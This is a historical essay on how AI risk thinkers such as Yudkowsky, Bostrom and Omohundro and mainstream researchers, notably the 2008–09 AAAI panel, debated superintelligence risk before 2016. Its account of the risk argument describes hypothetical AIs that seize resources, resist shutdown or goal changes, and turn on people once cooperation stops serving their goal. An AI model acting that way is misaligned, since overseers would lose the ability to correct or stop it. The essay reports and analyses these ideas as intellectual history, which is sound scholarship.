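# Public exchanges between AI risk thinkers and mainstream AI researchers before 2016

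## The two groups and what they disagreed about

Between about 2000 and the end of 2015, a small group of writers argued that machines more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Most established researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) who heard the argument doubted or dismissed it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) noted that the dispute took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that it reduced both sides to caricatures. Bostrom recalled "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention". It is less clear how much attention the risk thinkers paid to mainstream researchers, and that question arises in all the exchanges of the period.

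### The AI risk thinkers

Many of the AI risk thinkers came out of transhumanism, a movement that looks to technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. In the 1990s some of them met in an online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation in California. Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student in London. Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to speed up AI development. He then began to worry about what such systems might do, and the danger became the institute's main subject after it started work in Silicon Valley in 2005. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005.

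Other contributors included the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Yudkowsky's colleagues Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and research associate at FHI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) records a disagreement within the group over whether one machine could outpace the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky thought plausible and Hanson did not.

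The group self-published much of its work in institute reports and blog posts, above all on LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Some of it went through academic publishers. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited, and Bostrom also wrote for philosophy journals. Little of the group's work appeared in venues where machine-learning researchers read one another's results. The group considered work good if it reasoned carefully from stated premises, with tools from analytic philosophy, probability theory and economics. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian, and he thought that serious academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves.

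### The mainstream AI researchers

The mainstream researchers were people with established careers in academic or industrial AI, regardless of their views on the risk. Their field's founding document, the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, included self-improving machines among its ambitions. Programs that did well in the laboratory then proved useless in everyday situations, funding collapsed more than once, and researchers divided the problem into parts such as vision and speech. According to Khatchadourian, this retreat made questions about the consequences of success seem distant, "even silly", and left outsiders free to take them up.

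These researchers worked in universities and company laboratories, and their main scientific society in the United States was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They published in peer-reviewed conferences and journals, and they valued systems that worked and results that others could measure. By 2015, for example, a Google network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, compared with about 5 per cent for people. No comparable test existed for claims about superhuman machines. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told Khatchadourian that his standard for such claims was "Show me the evidence."

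Mainstream AI researchers had no official position, so one professor's remark is weak evidence of what the profession thought. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's best-known textbook, openly supported Bostrom. Richard Sutton, a widely cited Canadian computer scientist, gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would never arrive and a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2030. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of long-range predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the sceptics as continually reacting to many different claims rather than forming an organised camp.

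### The risk argument

The argument took its standard form between about 2007 and 2014. Its authors varied the wording, but it has five steps.

1. **Human-level AI is possible.** The term means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work; another name for it is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. If the brain is a biological machine, nothing in principle prevents people from building another machine that does what it does.

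2. **An intelligence explosion may follow.** I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave this idea its name in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be a superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

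3. **Intelligence does not fix goals.** Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could have that skill in the highest degree and still have no aim except to compute the digits of pi.

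4. **Most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist change.** Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. With more computers and more energy, the pi machine computes more digits. If someone switches it off, or gives it another goal, it computes fewer. It therefore has reason to acquire the computers and to prevent the interference, although nobody programmed it to value either wealth or survival.

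5. **A badly specified goal could therefore be fatal.** People use matter and energy that could go into computing pi, and they might interfere. Bostrom's machine would cooperate for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and would turn on people once it expected more digits without them. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), put the conclusion in a sentence: a self-improving AI might grow too powerful for people to stop, and if its goals differed from theirs the result could be disastrous.

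The intelligence explosion is the most speculative of these steps, and its defenders hedged it. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument formally in 2010, in a version reproduced in the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+ (more capable than people), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (far more capable again). Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", or unless something gets in the way. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's short statement of its case. Each improvement makes a system better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements run out first. They expected the first pressure to be stronger. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right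 program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence was near any ceiling. These are reasons to take a fast explosion seriously, but they don't include an estimate of its speed.

The orthogonality thesis claims less than its critics often supposed. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. This reply defends the possibility of such a machine but does not show that engineers are likely to build one. Arguing that they are likely to requires the further premise that human values are hard to specify. Yudkowsky and colleagues supported this premise by arguing that what people ultimately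 care about is extremely complicated and that introspection does not reveal the complexity. They added that fixing today's values in place would also be a mistake, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Instrumental convergence has the most detailed reasoning behind it, and Omohundro worked it out before Bostrom named it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people designed them carefully. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in Memphis in March 2008, used the example of a chess-playing robot. A change to the robot's software affects all its future games, so it has reason to study itself and be clear about its goal before changing anything. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, since someone who prefers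 Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system without such flaws behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The robot will protect that function and resist being unplugged, because it would play less chess if its goal changed or it were switched off.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, Bostrom observed, but few have a drive to do it. Both men allowed exceptions. Omohundro meant tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them, so one could reply that competent engineers would counteract them. Bostrom conceded that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it had rivals of similar power or no easy way to expand. The danger is therefore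 greatest from a machine that is already far more powerful than its rivals, and much of the argument for expecting such a machine depends on the intelligence explosion. Even a modest goal doesn't guarantee safety. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

The institute proposed what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it rewrites itself. It compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill. A machine with the right goals would likewise refuse to change them. The task was to build an AI that prefers to be friendly, because an AI with other preferences would treat an added conscience as one more obstacle to get around.

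### Kurzweil's forecasts and film robots

Many replies to the risk thinkers addressed claims made by other people, such as Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), held that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, while its successor grows faster still, so that overall progress is exponential. Fisher and Severini explain that he extended this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, which he called the Singularity. His model drew heavily on Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chips doubling in capacity at regular intervals.

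The risk argument does not depend on such a curve or date. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI was probably a software problem needing new insight, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) likewise warned that hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will come, and recommended doubting confident forecasts in either direction. Film robots are a separate source of confusion. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. They feared instead that an AI would be indifferent to people, who in Yudkowsky's best-known phrase are "made of atoms" that the AI "can use for something else".

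Both confusions appeared in November 2014 in a conversation titled "The Myth of AI" on the website Edge.org. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people worried about AI offered only a prediction based on Moore's law, and the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* answered that neither man had described MIRI's argument, and that Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something was the orthogonality thesis. Neither man was an AI researcher, so the exchange is better evidence about public discussion than about views within the field.

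The risk thinkers were partly responsible for the confusion. Yudkowsky's institute had "Singularity" in its name for more than a decade, and Kurzweil helped to start its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, so a busy professor could understandably think that they were all making the same claims. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and based his dates on surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini think even those surveys may have over-represented people who already shared Kurzweil's outlook.

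Timing nonetheless mattered to the dispute. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that many of the disagreements came down to time scale. He had looked into the deeper questions decades earlier and concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. MIRI said in its reply to the Edge contributors that Bostrom and many others at FHI and MIRI expected human-level AI later than the field's most cited living scientists did. MIRI wanted work to start early because it expected the safety problem to take decades. The two groups could agree on when human-level AI would arrive and still disagree about whether anyone could do useful work before then.

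### The exchanges, 2000 to 2015

- **2000:** Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI; Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2006:** The first Singularity Summit meets at Stanford. Summits follow every year until 2012, and some AI researchers speak at them.
- **2008:** Omohundro speaks in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence; Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter appears.
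- **2008–2009:** An AAAI panel considers long-term risks and meets at Asilomar, California.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens, and its members begin to discuss AI researchers there.
- **2011–2013:** A LessWrong member interviews AI researchers about risk; Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller poll experts on dates.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which AI researchers review; the Edge conversation follows.
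- **January 2015:** AI researchers and risk thinkers meet in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *From the New Yorker Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia* (2015) credits the meeting, which it hosted, with helping to launch a safety research programme backed by Elon Musk.
- **2015:** AI researchers answer the argument in essays and press remarks, among them a comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

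### Four tests for an exchange

Counting hostile remarks would say little about the distance between the groups. Four questions are more useful, and they apply equally to both sides.

1. **Did the speaker address the argument actually made?** Smolin's objection about Moore's law does not. An objection that self-improvement would soon meet diminishing returns does, whether or not it is correct. A risk thinker who calls AI researchers reckless has to meet the same standard, and deal with reasons that those researchers gave.

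2. **Did the other side answer?** A reply counts if it takes up the particular objection. Restating the original case does not count.

3. **Did either side go to the other's venues?** An AI researcher might speak at a Singularity Summit or comment on LessWrong, and a risk thinker might submit a paper to an AAAI conference. Such visits cost time and expose the visitor to an unsympathetic audience, so they are better evidence of interest than a comment made at home.

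4. **Did anyone change their mind?** This is the hardest to establish, since people rarely announce it. The best evidence is a dated statement before the exchange and a different one after it, with the exchange given as a reason.

The kind of record also affects how well it shows what people thought. A committee report contains what its members were willing to sign, so it shows their common ground better than their private doubts. A press quotation is a sentence or two that a reporter picked from a longer conversation. A forum comment preserves the writer's own words in full, but it comes from one person and was often written quickly for a friendly audience.

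## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Before 2015, mainstream AI researchers examined the risk argument collectively only once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, commissioned a year-long study of the long-term future of AI, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. One of its three subgroups considered whether an intelligence explosion might happen and whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the main findings in August 2009 in an interim report of a few pages, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

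In the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had sensed that AAAI would eventually need to take a public position, because "the technorati" and people worried about intelligent machines were growing louder. The risk thinkers were a small part of that group, and Kurzweil was far better known than they were.

### Who took part and who did not

AAAI lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Almost all were computer scientists, among them Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng. In 2015, Dietterich wrote an article on AI risk with Horvitz, and Ng made the remark about Mars. The closest to outsiders were Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edwina Rissland, who worked on AI and law.

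Nobody on the list came from the Singularity Institute or FHI. Horvitz and Selman did not mention inviting or consulting either institute, nor did Horvitz when he described the study again in 2014. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, suggest an explanation: Horvitz intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, observed that nobody from machine ethics had attended either. That small field, in which both of them worked, studies how machines might make moral decisions, so its members had an obvious interest in the subject.

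The panel therefore did little to bring the two groups together. AI researchers privately discussed an argument that came largely from outside their field, and none of its current advocates were there to correct a misreading.

### What AAAI asked the panel to consider

The panel's terms of reference were broader than its report. AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect of machines reaching "human-level" abilities or surpassing human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. It also asked whether research guidelines, or policies to constrain autonomous systems, would be worthwhile. The aim was to address both "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the distant future.

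AAAI named Good and Vernor Vinge as writers on the intelligence explosion. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people. Horvitz evidently knew this history well. John Markoff, who wrote the New York Times story, commented on the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that he had learned about Good from an interview with Horvitz. The blogger had found the meeting dull when he knew it only from the newspaper. After reading the terms of reference, he added that the official mission was more ambitious than Markoff's article had suggested, and that he was impressed.

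The terms of reference don't mention two more recent versions of the argument that were already available. Omohundro had given his talk in Memphis in March 2008, a few months before the panel began work, and Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter came out the same year.

### From telephone calls to Asilomar

The participants talked by email and telephone for several months, in three subgroups.

| Subgroup | Chair | Main subjects | Main proposals |
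|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control, guidelines | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion; loss of control; rules for autonomous systems | Research on verifying complex systems; a better definition of "intelligence explosion"; reassurance for the public |
| Potentially disruptive advances | Milind Tambe | Privacy; cooperation between people and machines; criminal and hostile uses | Better privacy methods; systems that explain their reasoning; security research before AI-driven malware appears |
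| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz | Liability; medical and military decisions; machines that simulate emotion | More research, with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars |

They then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25. Etzioni and Grosz are among those missing from it.

Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. They had halted some experiments beforehand, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work resumed. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they welcomed the association with scientists' social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. But they said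 the biologists had faced a sudden advance that needed urgent attention, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace that its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought that the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

The panel first presented its work to other researchers at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in Pasadena, on 15 July. The conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session moderated by Horvitz and Selman, with six panellists due to speak. The six included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had handled the intelligence explosion. The programme gives no reason, and he may have been unable to come.

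*Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist article, reported what the audience heard. The panel agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but its members' estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. They had discussed a runaway chain of self-improving machines at length and accepted that one was theoretically possible, but most doubted that it would happen in the foreseeable future. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich said. Software that could impersonate a phone's owner after studying their messages and bank details seemed a more realistic danger. Mitchell thought that criminals could build it, since researchers could.

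### The subgroup on pace, concerns and control

The interim report contains neither the unanimous agreement nor the range of dates. Horvitz and Selman began their account of McAllester's subgroup with fears among "lay people" that science fiction had popularised for decades. They complained that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems in applied AI. They divided the radical outcomes into utopia, for which they cited Kurzweil, and catastrophe, which they traced to popular novels and films about out-of-control robots.

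The panel rejected both. "There was overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion," the chairs wrote, and they reported the same doubt about a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. They did not say how many panellists shared it or how strongly. Three proposals with different aims followed.

The panel's first proposal was research on understanding and verifying everything that a complex computer system might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behaviour will stay within stated limits. Engineers want this for aircraft software whatever they think of superintelligence, so the panel could recommend it without accepting any of the risk argument. The research is still relevant to that argument. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that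 the panel had reviewed work on formal successors to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people. He added that progress on safe behaviour would bear on worries about loss of control.

Verification would have addressed only some of those worries. It checks a machine against a specification, and the risk thinkers feared that the specification would be wrong. Bostrom's machine that computes the digits of pi does exactly what its designers asked. A proof that it would keep doing so would not be reassuring unless the designers had also specified everything it must not do along the way.

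Some panellists also wanted "intelligence explosion" defined better and its possible forms described separately. Technical work could then show how likely and how dangerous each form was. This was sensible, because someone could reasonably expect one form and dismiss another. Good had imagined a machine that already surpassed people at all intellectual work, but one can also imagine a much weaker program that improves only itself, or an acceleration spread over decades and thousands of laboratories. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing on a blog about very similar distinctions in late 2008, while the panel was at work.

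The request makes the panel's verdict harder to interpret. If the term still needed a definition, it is unclear which kind of explosion the panellists thought unlikely. A sceptic could answer that anyone may doubt a vague claim, and that the people who make it should clarify it. That is a fair defence of private doubt, but a weaker basis for the remaining proposal, to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

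The panel wanted scientists to explain why they felt comfortable and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. This was understandable, since the field had lost its funding more than once. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opinion hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. But Horvitz and Selman did not include the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable in the report.

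Campbell said the panellists knew of no project that could lead to a system capable of improving itself. Dietterich added that much AI research was aimed at "idiot-savants", programs that excelled at a single narrow task. This is decent evidence that an intelligence explosion was not imminent in 2009, but it has no bearing on what would happen once somebody built such a system. The panellists also could not all have taken equal comfort from how far off human-level AI seemed, since at least one estimate put it only 20 years away.

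The panel's position therefore overlapped with the risk argument more than its tone suggests. Its members accepted the first step, that human-level AI is possible. They allowed that the second step, an intelligence explosion, was possible in theory but doubted that it was near. Neither the interim report nor the press coverage contains any argument about the remaining steps, which concern whether intelligence determines a machine's goals and why most goals would lead it to gather resources and resist interference.

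The choice of names may help explain the gap. Horvitz and Selman named only two authors in the report, Kurzweil and Asimov. They did not mention Good or Vinge, who both appear in the terms of reference, or Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. The chairs wrote that participants had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they did not identify that writing or give a bibliography. Some panelists may have read the risk thinkers, but people who read the report would have learned about an optimistic futurist and frightening films without finding out that anyone had made a reasoned case that AI could cause a catastrophe.

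### The New York Times story

Many people first heard of the panel from Markoff's story of 25 July 2009, which appeared before the interim report. The story was headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and ran with a photograph of a robot plugging itself in, captioned "Servant now, master later?" It opened with a self-recharging robot, computer viruses that nobody could stop and Predator drones. Its second paragraph described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control.

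Further down, the story agrees with the interim report. The scientists thought HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off, and they "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". They worried about robots that could kill autonomously, which they thought already existed or soon would, about criminals using AI, and about jobs. The headline was right that the scientists were worried but misleading about why. Anyone who read no further would have thought AI researchers held a fear that most of the panel had rejected.

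In the story, Markoff also described Horvitz as looking for ways to guide research so that it improved society and did not lead to "a technological catastrophe". One possibility was to carry out some of the research in a high-security laboratory. The interim report that Horvitz and Selman published in August contains no such suggestion, and the surviving documents do not explain why. The idea may have been a passing thought in an interview, or the chairs may have toned down their language after seeing the headline.

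In his most quotable remark, Horvitz said that something new had happened in the past five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion", he said, and their ideas resembled "the Rapture", the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the age. Markoff placed the quotation between a passage on Kurzweil's promises of longer life and greater wealth and one on Kurzweil's following in Silicon Valley. In that context, the remark fits the hope that technology will save people much better than the fear that it will kill them. Horvitz was also commenting on why people find an idea attractive, not on whether it is correct. He took the subject more seriously than the remark alone suggests, since he also told Markoff that computer scientists must respond to notions of superintelligent machines, and he had spent a year organising a response.

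Mitchell told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and believing that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist alarmed by the prospect of superhuman machines, were "far off in their predictions". The meeting made him want to speak out, particularly about how much personal data companies and others were collecting. These exchanges rarely record both when and why someone changed their mind. But Mitchell did not say that he had come to accept Joy's or Kurzweil's predictions.

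### McAllester's dissent

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, did not share its overall scepticism. He led the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a computer science institute. He described his views to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist with a widely read blog, who published them in *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009) on 31 July, six days after the New York Times story. Fortnow thought the Times story "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

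McAllester would not name a date for the singularity, but he thought it could happen within the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help lines became helpful. He then expected what he called the AI chain reaction, in which a computer turns itself into a better computer and repeats the process.

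He reversed Good's order of events, since he thought machines would need the chain reaction to do everything people can do. On that view, self-improvement could begin well below human level, which makes the panel's wish for clearer definitions seem even more sensible.

Fortnow disagreed with him, on different grounds from the panel's. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a capacity for reasoning beyond any machine. "We are more than Turing machines," he wrote, referring to the standard mathematical model of a computer, and he concluded that there would never be a singularity. He was rejecting the first step of the risk argument, which the panellists had told IJCAI they all accepted. Several readers pressed him to explain how people were more than Turing machines. One compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who thought that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

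Fortnow's post is a short, second-hand summary of a conversation. Fortnow reports that McAllester thought an intelligence explosion was certain, but not whether he thought it dangerous, so the post is not enough evidence to count McAllester as an ally of Yudkowsky. It does show that "overall skepticism" covered a wide range of opinion. The panellist in charge of the question was at least as sure of an explosion as most risk thinkers were, and nobody could guess this from the interim report.

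### The missing final report, and the replies

Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel had not yet issued its final report. Three years later they reprinted *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the abstract still included this statement. AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report, slides from the IJCAI session and a reference to the New York Times story. In 2018, Grosz and Stone sent readers to that page for the panel's findings. The panel seems never to have issued a final report.

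This limits what we can infer from the panel about the profession. Two people summarised the views of 25, and the other 23 signed nothing. There was no published vote, no minority statement and no fuller version that might have given the reasons.

Yudkowsky responded to the panel on LessWrong. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who wrote about the dangers of AI, objected to the panel's advice on reassurance. He quoted its sentence about outreach and argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis and that technology can in time do whatever is physically possible. He granted that people might keep control of the machines, but he feared the people in control: owners who put everyone else out of work,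 dictators with robot armies, and a rich minority who could buy intelligence and leave others unable even to learn their language. The panel had discussed some of these subjects in its other subgroups, so Hibbard objected mostly to its soothing tone.

The 2012 reprint came with two invited comments. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, attributed the panel's caution to the field's disappointment. He wrote that researchers fall back on a narrow idea of AI when there is no breakthrough, but that one might come before long. He gave deep learning as an example of promising work, and warned that dismissing the extreme scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was much friendlier. He highlighted points he agreed with, above all the value of better collaboration between people and machines. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity,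 because more and more people would work on it.

*Singularity Hypotheses* also contained Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter on machine ethics. By 2012, the panel's findings and the Singularity Institute's argument were therefore available in one book, though neither was a reply to the other.

### How opinion had shifted by 2015

Horvitz continued the panel's work in early 2014, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, by proposing to colleagues at Stanford a study of AI and society that would report every five years for a century. His framing memo included loss of control among 18 topics. In it he asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might arise and what research would help people understand "the occurrence of an 'intelligence explosion'". He wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that research might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible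 or indicate how to make them less likely. The panel had proposed in 2009 to tell the public the answer, but Horvitz now treated the question as open. He still thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

Grosz, who chaired the new study's standing committee, summarised the old panel for IJCAI in 2015. The findings listed in her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, include "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and dystopian or utopian futures. Her summary fits McAllester's dissent better than the interim report does, although changes in opinion over the intervening six years may have influenced it.

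Selman, the other co-chair, gave the clearest account of the change in *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?* (2015), a set of slides that the Future of Life Institute put online. He recalled the panel's general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that warnings about risk "came from outside AI" and that the panellists had found them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. This is the best evidence that the panel knew of such warnings and discounted them, and that its members remembered them partly as coming from outside the field. Selman did not say whose warnings he meant, and they could have been Yudkowsky's, Joy's or film-makers'.

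Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptions. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to the methods they already had. He also pointed to commercial investment on a scale new to the field, and to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on those ideas, and few had predicted their success.

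None of these reasons is an argument from the risk thinkers. By Selman's account, AI researchers changed their minds because of results in their own laboratories. One of those results, the success of deep learning, even counted somewhat against the Singularity Institute, which had described AI in 2010 as a software problem in need of new insight. Selman took it as support for the rival view that hardware had been holding the field back. He was speaking for himself, and other researchers may have been more influenced by the risk thinkers' writing. Still, he had co-chaired the 2009 panel and could easily have credited the risk thinkers if they had persuaded him.

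Selman listed "Friendly AI by design" among the things the field might do, using Yudkowsky's term and writing Stuart Russell's name beside it. He suggested provable limits on a system's behaviour, or separate AI modules to monitor a running system. He saw no consensus yet on what to do, and doubted that a ban like the biologists' would work, because the technology behind a lethal drone also has ordinary uses.

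AAAI (2025) is the report of a later presidential panel, which included Horvitz, Selman and five other members of the earlier one. Its chapter on ethics and safety, led by Russell and Vincent Conitzer, treats the argument about goals that was missing in 2009 as a serious concern. The argument is that people will very likely specify objectives wrongly, and that almost any objective gives a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The chapter also explains that AI researchers had been reticent earlier because several rounds of over-promising had taught them not to speculate about the future, which they left to philosophers such as Bostrom.

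## What risk thinkers wrote about AI researchers on forums

In November 2009, three months after the AAAI panel published its interim report, LessWrong members collected questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. Robin Hanson, who had debated the intelligence explosion with him the year before, asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not agree with his main claims. In response, commenters on *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) argued mostly about the panel and whether Yudkowsky should care what its members thought.

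### The 2009 exchange about the panel

Yudkowsky asked which experts Hanson had in mind. Hanson meant people who worked on AI or long-term economic growth. He had sampled their opinions informally and would not name them. Yudkowsky said he knew of no academics except Hanson and Bostrom who had even tried to consider the arguments. He later remembered Omohundro and Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher, and said Cheeseman had taken some time to appreciate how fast an intelligence explosion could be. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, thought a majority agreed once someone had stated the claims precisely. He blamed most of the disagreement from people who shared Hanson's position on their libertarian dislike of a single system in control.

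Hanson then brought up the AAAI panel and said that some of its members had surely considered the arguments to some degree. Yudkowsky said he hadn't "particularly looked at that" and expected that his colleagues would have told him about any serious analysis. Hanson quoted the panel's report and argued that people who had discussed an intelligence explosion must have noticed that a smarter machine might improve itself faster. Yudkowsky replied that the report listed no arguments. He said he respected Horvitz but suspected that the panellists had exchanged first impressions and moved on.

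Hanson asked how much of Yudkowsky's writing a world-class AI expert would have to read before Yudkowsky felt obliged to explain their disagreement. Yudkowsky said that an expert need not have read any of it. He wanted what he called a modular analysis, which breaks the question into parts and argues for a conclusion about each. He would take notice if a critic proposed a different account of how self-improvement feeds on itself and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well. He gave the example of the philosopher David Chalmers, an outsider to the subject who had analysed it this way at the Singularity Summit. He described the panellists as "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in", but said he had no evidence that they had made more than a snap judgment.

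Hanson replied bluntly that Yudkowsky had not put his key arguments into a compact form, in standard terminology, and submitted them to standard journals. He added that Yudkowsky had not asked any of the panellists for their reasons, and that Horvitz would have to "show up" before Yudkowsky would listen. Hanson thought this looked like "a status pissing contest", with each side waiting for the other to admit its lower rank. He said that no conversation would take place as a result, and that Yudkowsky could then say nobody had shown him any reasons.

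Yudkowsky called this slightly silly. He said that if Horvitz asked, he would send Horvitz his chapter from Bostrom's volume, then take whatever time he needed to organise his blog posts, with summaries. But he did not expect senior researchers to notice him unless he put in "a HUGE amount of effort", and probably not even then, so he had not tried. He had talked a little with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Stuart Russell's co-author on the field's best-known textbook. Norvig had been interested mostly in how to specify a friendly AI's goals, and Yudkowsky did not think they had discussed the speed of an intelligence explosion much.

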